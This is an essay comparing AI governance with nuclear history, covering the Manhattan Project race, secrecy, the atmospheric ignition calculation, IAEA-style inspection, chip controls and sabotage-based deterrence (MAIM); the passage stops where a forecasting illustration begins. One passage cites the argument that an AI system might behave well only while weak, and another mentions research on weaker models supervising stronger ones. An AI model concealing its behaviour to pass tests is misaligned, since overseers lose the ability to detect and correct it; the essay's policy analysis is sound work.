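When people asked Geoffrey Hinton how he could work on a technology that might be dangerous, he used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saying that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. In May 2023, as he left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer said this.

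Oppenheimer made the remark at his security hearing in 1954, while explaining why he had dropped his objections to developing the hydrogen bomb when an elegant design appeared in 1951. He added that you argue about what to do with the thing only after it works. The remark is probably an accurate description of how scientists behave, but it doesn't justify that behavior. The quotation also didn't change Hinton's mind. He said he was worried because language models were improving rapidly, and he stopped using the quotation after that.

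Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened that July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, saw it in San Francisco with several colleagues. He told TIME that there was "nervous laughter" during the scenes in which the physicists discuss whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped the film would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it had failed to. He thought *The Social Network* had managed this for start-up founders.

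Neither man seems to have changed his view because of the film. Altman had told a *New York Times* reporter in 2019 that OpenAI aspired to the scale of the Manhattan Project, so he already saw it mainly as a great feat of science. Clark liked the amount of political infighting in the film. He said technologists assume that people will listen to them because they built the thing, but "you can build it and you can lose the larger political game." He wanted governments to take over much of the decision-making from AI companies, through bodies with enough power to frighten the companies. He had addressed the UN Security Council on AI three days before the film opened, and the film gave him a good example for an argument he was already making.

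Other viewers found different warnings in the film. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* pointed to badly paid labour, biased decisions about housing and sentencing, and the energy that large models consume. These problems are real, but they do not much resemble anything that happened at Los Alamos.

### Racing a rival who had stopped

The scientists who started the bomb programmes mostly wanted to build a bomb before Hitler did. Frisch and Peierls wrote in their 1940 memorandum that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. Frisch later explained that the idea for the bomb was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

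German chemists discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Its scientists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany could also have afforded a bomb. Ord notes that it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it had too few exceptional physicists, partly because the Nazis had driven so many out.

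In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb. Its advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. The Americans, who did not know this, appointed General Leslie Groves to run their own project that September and gave it top priority. They had spent about $15 million until then and spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years, so nearly all of their effort came after Germany had decided against a full-scale one.

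Ord is puzzled that the Allies spied so little on the German atomic programme, though they went to great trouble to sabotage its supplies. The Allies had some clues. Rhodes recounts that Niels Bohr escaped from Denmark in 1943 with a sketch from Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist on the project. Hans Bethe looked at it in Los Alamos and asked whether the Germans meant to drop a reactor on the Allies. They got firm evidence only in late 1944, when American investigators following the armies into Europe found German papers.

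Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, wrote in 1985 that he asked to leave Los Alamos when it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, on hearing that Germany had been defeated. The difference matters because, by his own account, Rotblat left while the war in Europe was still being fought, once the reason for building the bomb had disappeared. Hardly anyone else left. The reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct, which is close to Oppenheimer's remark about sweetness.

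Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) connects this episode with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, believed from secret intelligence that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles and might destroy America's bombers in a surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks and stayed out of the pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, compared with about forty for the United States.

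Belfield thinks AI researchers could make the same mistake. In Ellsberg's memoir he recognised the long hours, blunt arguments and sense of knowing about a danger that outsiders had missed. He feared that AI researchers would one day become convinced that a rival, most likely China, was close to artificial general intelligence, and would support a crash programme that made the danger worse. He advises looking for evidence first, such as researchers who stop publishing, large purchases of computing power or unusual government spending.

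Readers of Belfield's essay raised two good objections. The first was that he was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a race. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Ord largely agrees, but adds that signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one. The second objection was that Belfield had picked cases that suited him, since the Americans also underestimated rivals. For instance, they expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to show which error is more common. A version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also includes the caveat that not all sprints are mistaken.

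The lesson applies to AI only if developers are wrong about what their rivals are doing. Competing AI companies are not, because their rivals sell their models to the public. The lesson applies more strongly to governments, whose secret programmes are hard to see. It also applies more strongly to whether a company's competitors would slow down if it did, which the company cannot learn from their products. In 2015, Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first, on the assumption that Google would carry on regardless. He was probably right, but founding another competitor was not a good way to test that assumption.

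The comparison also fails on the purpose of the race. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb to deter the use of another bomb, and finishing second would have been enough for that. A company that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence gains no such protection by building its own, unless it can control the one it builds. People who cite the race against Hitler also tend to leave out that the scientists kept going after learning they had no rival, once they had the laboratory, the money and a design that nearly worked.

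### Secrecy and Soviet spies

Szilard tried to slow German work on an atomic bomb by keeping nuclear research secret. In a second historical report, which MIRI published in October 2015, Katja Grace studied how well this worked. She concluded that his secret patent achieved nothing, but that he later persuaded colleagues to withhold many sensitive results. The secrecy largely ended in 1939, when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing how many neutrons fission releases, and several governments began nuclear programmes. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the Germans somewhat, but they fell so far behind for other reasons that it may not have mattered.

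The best evidence for Szilard's policy of secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and graphite is cheap and works well if it is pure. Szilard stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing measurements that showed this. German scientists made a mistake in their own measurements, ruled graphite out and came to depend on heavy water, whose only source the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's paper might have alerted the Germans to their mistake. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists openly published work on graphite, and that countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed.

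Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. In September 1941 the spy John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the British report that Briggs had filed away, so Soviet officials had it at about the same time as American scientists. The physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in total, and historians often credit them with saving the Soviet program one or two years. Soviet physicists also learned from the secrecy itself when they noticed that well-known American names had disappeared from the journals.

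Ord concludes that an AI company should not expect a long lead, because ideas leaked even from a wartime laboratory in the desert within two months to two years. The company therefore cannot plan to build a powerful system first and work out how to control it while its rivals catch up. He acknowledges that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including many sympathisers in Western universities, but expects spying to remain effective.

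His conclusion holds only if AI secrets are at least as easy to steal as atomic ones, and in one respect they are easier. Fuchs gave the Soviets plans but no plutonium, so they still had to build reactors and factories. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished system and needs only the computers to run it. Employees also take ideas about training with them when they change jobs.

Secrecy also affected people inside the project, which admirers of Szilard's discretion often forget. Rotblat had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Belfield adds that the 1961 estimate of four Soviet missiles was classified above top secret, which helped the myth of the missile gap survive. A company that hides its results from competitors may also hide them from the people best placed to notice a mistake.

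### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working with Oppenheimer, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases more heat, which might cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere burned. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

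The physicists could calculate whether this was possible. A fire of this kind spreads only if the burning region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, chiefly as radiation. Both rates depend on temperature, so the physicists had to determine whether the gain could exceed the loss at any temperature a bomb might produce. Bethe and others soon concluded that it could not, and that Teller's first assumptions had been too pessimistic.

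Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fuller argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses outweighed the gains. They also wrote that the argument's complexity and lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made more work highly desirable. The report came thirteen months after the first test, although people sometimes cite it as the check that made that test safe.

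The famous figure of "three in a million" is poorly sourced. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report gives no probability. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that he had demanded a firm conclusion that a bomb could not ignite the air or sea. Bethe later insisted that this had never been possible. Nolan's film, in which Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances are "near zero", may leave viewers thinking that the physicists knowingly accepted a small risk.

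A calculation that rules out a disaster can still be wrong. Ord, who had examined this problem with colleagues in 2010, divides the risk in two:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | calculation right) × P(right) + P(disaster | calculation wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that the calculation has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious error, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then at least one in 100,000, however reassuring the calculation is. Los Alamos scientists did make a serious error in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the Castle Bravo explosion. They expected 5 megatons and got about three times as much. Ord thinks the 1942 check should have included a separate team and a group whose job was to argue against going ahead.

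AI developers cannot do the equivalent calculation. Teller had named one mechanism, and physicists could measure or bound the quantities that governed it. AI developers have no agreed list of the ways a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, and no theory that predicts from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. Testing does not solve this problem because, as Bostrom argued, a system might behave well only while it is weak.

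The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, nevertheless urged AI companies in 2025 to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which he called the Compton constant. He put it above 90 per cent. He and his colleagues had measured how often weaker models could supervise stronger ones in several games. That work is useful, but extending its results to the real world is a matter of judgement. Experts' estimates of this kind differ enormously, whereas Bethe and Teller eventually agreed about the risk of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. The comparison supports asking companies to show outsiders their reasoning more than it supports asking them for a number.

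### Who decides

Scientists had little say over the bomb once it worked. In July 1945 Szilard and some seventy others signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him. Bohr wanted to bring the Soviets in as partners to prevent an arms race. He interested Roosevelt in the idea, but Churchill blocked it. Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Truman overruled him. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance.

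This history lies behind Clark's remark about losing the political game. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, written about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Erik Torenberg (2026) uses the same history to argue that the government ought to win. Torenberg works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He asks readers to imagine that in 1945 a private firm, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the bomb. Its chief executive, Oppenheimer, offers Truman two bombs with a switch that disarms them over cities. The company keeps its own bombs, which it can use without that restriction.

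Torenberg concedes that the right answer is not obvious. But he thinks that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, the only remaining choice is whom to trust with it, and anyone who objects to the government having that power must explain why somebody else deserves it. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic. Clark had said in 2023 that companies should not hold so much of that power.

The thought experiment works only if the company controls a single decisive weapon that the government cannot get elsewhere. But in 2026 the Pentagon could buy models from Anthropic's competitors, and the disputed limits concerned particular uses. The Manhattan Project also relied on private firms, such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant, but the government paid for everything and owned the result. Private investors paid for most of today's AI, and most of its customers are civilians.

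Torenberg's choice between Oppenheimer's friends and the government also leaves out Congress. In 1946, the scientists who had fought the War Department's bill helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. If Congress is willing to write the terms of military AI, neither the company nor the president has to settle them alone.

In June 1945, Oppenheimer sat on a panel of four scientists who advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. He also discouraged the circulation of Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. People who see him as a victim tend to forget that he did these things while he had influence. His later defeat does not show that scientists would have chosen differently had they been in charge.

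An AI executive has more control over the finished technology than Oppenheimer had. Once Los Alamos handed over the bomb, the army did not need the laboratory's permission to use it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it, at least until it releases the weights or installs the system on someone else's machines. The company's employees are more like the scientists of 1945, because their main power is to refuse to work.

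Belfield urges researchers not to give up that power easily, but the atomic scientists who used it did so quietly. Rotblat kept his reasons for leaving to himself under pressure. Ellsberg believed that his father, who designed factories, was the only person to leave the hydrogen bomb project on principle. His father kept it secret too. Hinton explained his departure from Google to a newspaper, so colleagues who shared his doubts at least knew they were not alone.

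## Nuclear treaties and deterrence as models for AI policy, 2017 to 2026

Once scientists no longer controlled the atomic bomb, governments tried to limit the danger through treaties, inspections and threats of retaliation, and they did better than many people had expected. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts ten that have ever had them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

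People who think AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons have asked whether the methods used to control those weapons would also work for AI. They have proposed an international inspectorate for AI, controls on computer chips like those on uranium, and a form of deterrence in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. All three proposals rely on the nuclear analogy. Here, that term covers any comparison of AI with nuclear weapons or nuclear power, including their history, strategy and regulation.

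### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, then at Harvard, examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and what this implied for AI. Their study is among the earlier works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". She kept those that used a nuclear case or theory to recommend something about AI, and found more in their reference lists. She left out works that mentioned the comparison without studying it closely, and those that argued for extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

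That left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas:

- the early years of a powerful technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because researchers use it for more than copying institutions. They take concepts from it to describe rivalry. One group, for example, combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger. If a safety measure makes an immature system less likely to fail, a developer may release it sooner and lose the added safety. Researchers also draw warnings from nuclear policies that failed, and the analogy makes bold proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones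 seriously.

Hatz's selection of works limits what this finding can show. Researchers who decided that nuclear history has nothing to teach AI policy would have had little reason to write a study that qualified, and the search would not have found those who preferred to compare AI with electricity. The review therefore shows what people do with the nuclear analogy once they have adopted it, but not whether they reach better policies than people who use a different comparison or none.

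Some warnings also depend on more similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than Hatz suggests. A warning that an AI treaty will fail for the same reason as a nuclear one is a prediction by analogy, so it holds only if the same cause is at work. Hatz is right, though, that a difference can be informative, as when a researcher notices that inspectors can weigh plutonium but not software.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

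The warning that researchers draw most often comes from 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its most influential scientist, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The committee did not believe that inspectors alone could stop countries from misusing their own plants.

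Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added a provision that would let the authority's members punish a country that broke the rules, with no veto for permanent members of the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and the controls set up later. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

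Researchers disagree about which cause mattered most in the failure of the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND blame the plan's terms, which the Soviets saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe list more causes, including growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics.

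The lesson for AI policy depends on why the offer failed. If the terms were to blame, a fairer offer might have succeeded, and diplomats working on AI should concentrate on fairness. But better terms would not have helped if Stalin wanted a bomb regardless. This second explanation seems at least as likely, since Stalin already had bomb plans from his spies and could expect to have a bomb within a few years. A single case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge.

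They also take some encouragement from the episode. Between 1944 and 1951, they argue, the shock of the bomb led people to seriously consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. Other researchers have since revived the idea of international control for AI. But the early nuclear proposals did not lead to an agreement, and the one major nuclear treaty with nearly worldwide membership, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, came much later and required less of the great powers. Under it, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else.

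### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear power and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The AI version would work roughly like this:

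1. Governments agree on a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Smaller projects remain free of the new rules.
2. The agency tracks computing power and energy use to find projects above the threshold.
3. It inspects those systems, requires audits and tests whether they meet safety standards.
4. It can restrict how widely a company deploys a system, and set the level of security that the company must maintain.

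OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of their proposal and that individual countries then write it into law. They wanted it to exclude existing AI systems, whose risks they considered similar to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have put little burden on OpenAI at first.

The IAEA has considerably narrower powers than the body Altman and his colleagues proposed to model on it. A country that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records, take samples and install cameras and seals. They are looking for missing material, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It can report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot close a plant, and most of its safety standards are advisory.

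The most serious objection is that AI inspectors would have nothing like plutonium to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI inspectors have no comparable instrument for a model's weights, and the methods for reverse engineering trained networks do not yet produce evidence of danger that all experts would accept.

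Supporters reply that inspectors should check what they can count. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Inspectors might then confirm how much computing power a company had used to train a model. That would be enough to enforce a limit on the size of training runs but not a ban on dangerous abilities, because two models of the same size can differ in what they can do.

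A less familiar difference is which countries must accept inspection. The NPT requires full inspections of countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading systems. The IAEA is therefore a poor precedent for inspecting countries that already have a dangerous technology, though it is a reasonable one for keeping that technology from spreading to more countries.

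The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in June 2023, but member states have not created one. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead set up a scientific panel on AI to summarise research, a role closer to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The nuclear comparison probably helped put an international body on the agenda, but governments chose one much weaker than the IAEA.

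Other researchers take national regulators of nuclear power as their model. Hatz describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which an AI developer would have to show that certain risks were below a set level before going ahead. American nuclear regulators can use such numerical targets because engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, and can use those rates to estimate the probability of an accident that damages a reactor's core. AI developers have no such records for the failures that might lead to a catastrophe, so a precise figure from them would rest on judgement, as Tegmark's Compton constant does.

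### Counting chips like uranium

Scientific knowledge about the bomb leaked within a few years, yet most countries still cannot easily build one. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either usually takes large plants that are difficult to hide. Supporters of compute governance, the control of AI through its computing hardware, reason in the same way:

1. Training an advanced model takes algorithms, data and thousands of specialised chips.
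2. People can copy algorithms and data almost for free, but chips are physical objects that officials can count.
3. Only a few companies can make the best chips or the machines for manufacturing them.
4. Governments can therefore influence who trains the most powerful models by controlling who gets the chips.

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe proposed a diplomatic bargain based on this idea. He called it "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries help with nuclear power. Participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Hatz notes that such a club could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, a complaint many governments also make about the NPT.

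The comparison between chips and uranium is weakest after a model has been trained. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can copy them without limit, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than its makers needed to train it. Girish Sastry and his colleagues, who made the case for compute governance in 2024, acknowledge that nuclear history offers no direct parallel to this. They also note that chips, unlike uranium, are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect.

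The amount of hardware needed to reach a given level of AI ability also falls as methods improve, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium-235 needed for a given bomb design. OpenAI listed the falling cost of building superintelligence as a reason why stopping it would be hard. If officials keep the threshold where it is, a growing number of dangerous projects will fall below it, but if they keep lowering it, they will have to supervise a growing number of harmless ones.

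Sastry and his colleagues reply that they are borrowing only the idea of controlling an input, and do not claim that chips behave like uranium. This position is sensible, and the smaller claim it leaves them with is still useful. Frontier developers still need enormous data centres, so a government that withholds chips can delay a rival's most advanced projects. It cannot permanently prevent the rival from gaining a particular ability, so the policy's value depends on what people do with the extra time.

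The uranium comparison probably did not produce the American chip controls. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before most of the studies about compute governance appeared. It had also limited exports of computers to communist countries during the Cold War, so officials had a closer precedent than uranium.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of the sales say that America benefits when other countries depend on its technology. Amodei's comparison is a fair answer to that argument taken alone, because a larger market share does not justify a sale if the customer becomes much more dangerous.

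The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, objects that North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and that Amodei equates chips with the bomb when the supposed danger is the AI that people make with them. He also thinks people should drop the nuclear analogy entirely, because AI has many good uses and an atomic bomb has none. The point about North Korea is minor, since more weapons could still make it more dangerous. The other two are stronger. A chip is more like a centrifuge, which can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Selling centrifuges to a rival might still be unwise, but the seller would have to ask how many, to whom and under what supervision, and the comparison with finished weapons leaves out those questions.

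Amodei had argued for strict chip controls a year earlier, so the North Korean comparison is better evidence of how he defends the policy than of why he supports it. Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, though Amodei could still be right about the danger.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Neither could gain by striking first, a condition that strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD). In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, proposed an equivalent for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and their reasoning runs as follows:

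1. A country that alone controlled a superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals cannot rely on promises that neither will happen, so they have a strong reason to stop such a project.
3. They also have the means. Data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, the security of AI companies is weak, and a few suppliers make the best hardware.
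4. A country that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt a bid for dominance.

The sabotage would begin with covert operations and cyberattacks and, if those failed, extend to physical attacks on data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated AI research that could set off the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, responded the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections and adds his own in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. He also argues that neither would know when to attack, because progress has no obvious threshold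 and intelligence about it would be unreliable. In his view, each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr's best point is that MAIM reverses the condition that made MAD stable. MAD helped to keep the peace because the victim could always retaliate, so a first strike would not have worked, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that do.

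In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) largely accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD). They call the parallel "pedagogical" and say that MAIM more closely resembles American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence, which would tempt countries to attack each other under any policy. To reduce those dangers, they want governments to discuss which activities would provoke a response, use mild sabotage before anything more severe, and agree on inspections. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals, for example, have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

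This is a good defence of MAIM as a policy, but if MAIM works by a different mechanism from MAD, it loses its most impressive evidence, the decades in which the superpowers avoided nuclear war under MAD. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is more relevant and much less encouraging. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. Iraq and Iran were also far weaker than their attackers. When American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, they sounded out the Soviet Union and then held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. This shows that a great power may accept a rival's breakthrough when the alternative is war, but one case cannot establish what a great power would do about a superintelligence, which might seem far more threatening than a first bomb.

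MAIM also requires each side to know how far the other has progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Companies already use AI for part of their research, so full automation may arrive gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says governments can reduce the problem by improving their ability to monitor and sabotage rival projects.

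Better defences could undo this deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise countries not to harden their projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which requires companies to guard their model weights well. A company could protect its weights and leave its power supply exposed, but measures against thieves will often also work against foreign saboteurs.

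Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind and make its own society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could let the leader pull far ahead within months or years. They and Mazarr disagree about policy largely because they disagree about how fast AI will advance, which nuclear history cannot settle.

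### Smaller agreements

In September 2026, governments and companies took several steps that are closer to the minor agreements of the nuclear age than to Baruch's plan or the IAEA. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. The first proposal resembles the American practice of stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, which began in the late 1970s. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Two days later, according to Axios, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents.

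The nearest nuclear precedent for such a channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline requires very little of either side, since neither has to admit inspectors or give up weapons to use it. A direct line for emergencies is an obvious idea, so the resemblance does not show that anybody copied the hotline. But such a line fits a pattern that Jeffrey Ding found in American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarises his study, more complex safety technologies require more trust to share, because each side risks revealing sensitive information.

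Fujimoto and Benz also see a place for such measures, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, but doubt that the time is right for full AI arms control. Nuclear arms control has weakened too. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Electricity, the internet and encryption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the nuclear comparison almost entirely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually while people remained in control. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similarly slow pace, however quickly research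 advances.

They therefore oppose policies that try to confine powerful AI to a few companies or countries. Such limits become harder to enforce as models get cheaper, and concentrating AI in a few hands makes any single failure more damaging. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The electricity comparison is convincing for business because the same problem delays the benefits of AI. A hospital or bank must change its procedures before it gets much benefit from a new tool. The comparison is less convincing for misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for a bank to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defences lie outside the model, such as checks on people who order dangerous DNA. That is good advice, but it works only if the defenders act in time, and they often belong to slow organisations.

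The comparisons also draw attention to different issues. In its list of metaphors for AI, the Institute for Law & AI notes that the nuclear comparison emphasises races between states and the spread of weapons, while the electrical one emphasises industry, jobs and inequality. Fujimoto and Benz say they use nuclear arms control partly because people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence, which makes the argument easier to follow. Familiarity is a good reason to use a comparison in teaching, but it does not make the comparison better at predicting what will happen.

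Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, compares the features that mattered in governing four technologies, and declines to pick one as the comparison for AI. He chose the four because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways.

| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
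| The internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. Governments could try international controls like those on nuclear technology if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware they can monitor. If the risks are small, they could leave more to private bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking at genetic engineering, where scientists set many of the norms.

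Vermeer treats encryption, the scrambling of messages to keep them private, as a warning. The US government tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but people published it anyway, and American protections for free speech made the controls legally doubtful. Companies also deliberately weakened the versions they made for export, which left security holes that researchers were still finding decades later. He advises governments not to rely heavily on controlling software or model weights.

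His approach is more useful than arguing about whether AI "is" a nuclear weapon, though a single AI model can fit two of his categories. While a company is training the model, it needs a large data centre, as a bomb programme needs a large plant. After the company publishes the weights, they spread as easily as encryption software. A government that wants to follow the nuclear example therefore has to act before the weights are published.

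### An illustration: will major powers accept inspections of AI training?

Structured analogies is a forecasting method in which experts rate several past cases for similarity to the current one. It can show how much a prediction depends on the choice of comparison. This example uses invented scores to predict whether the major powers will accept international inspections of AI training.

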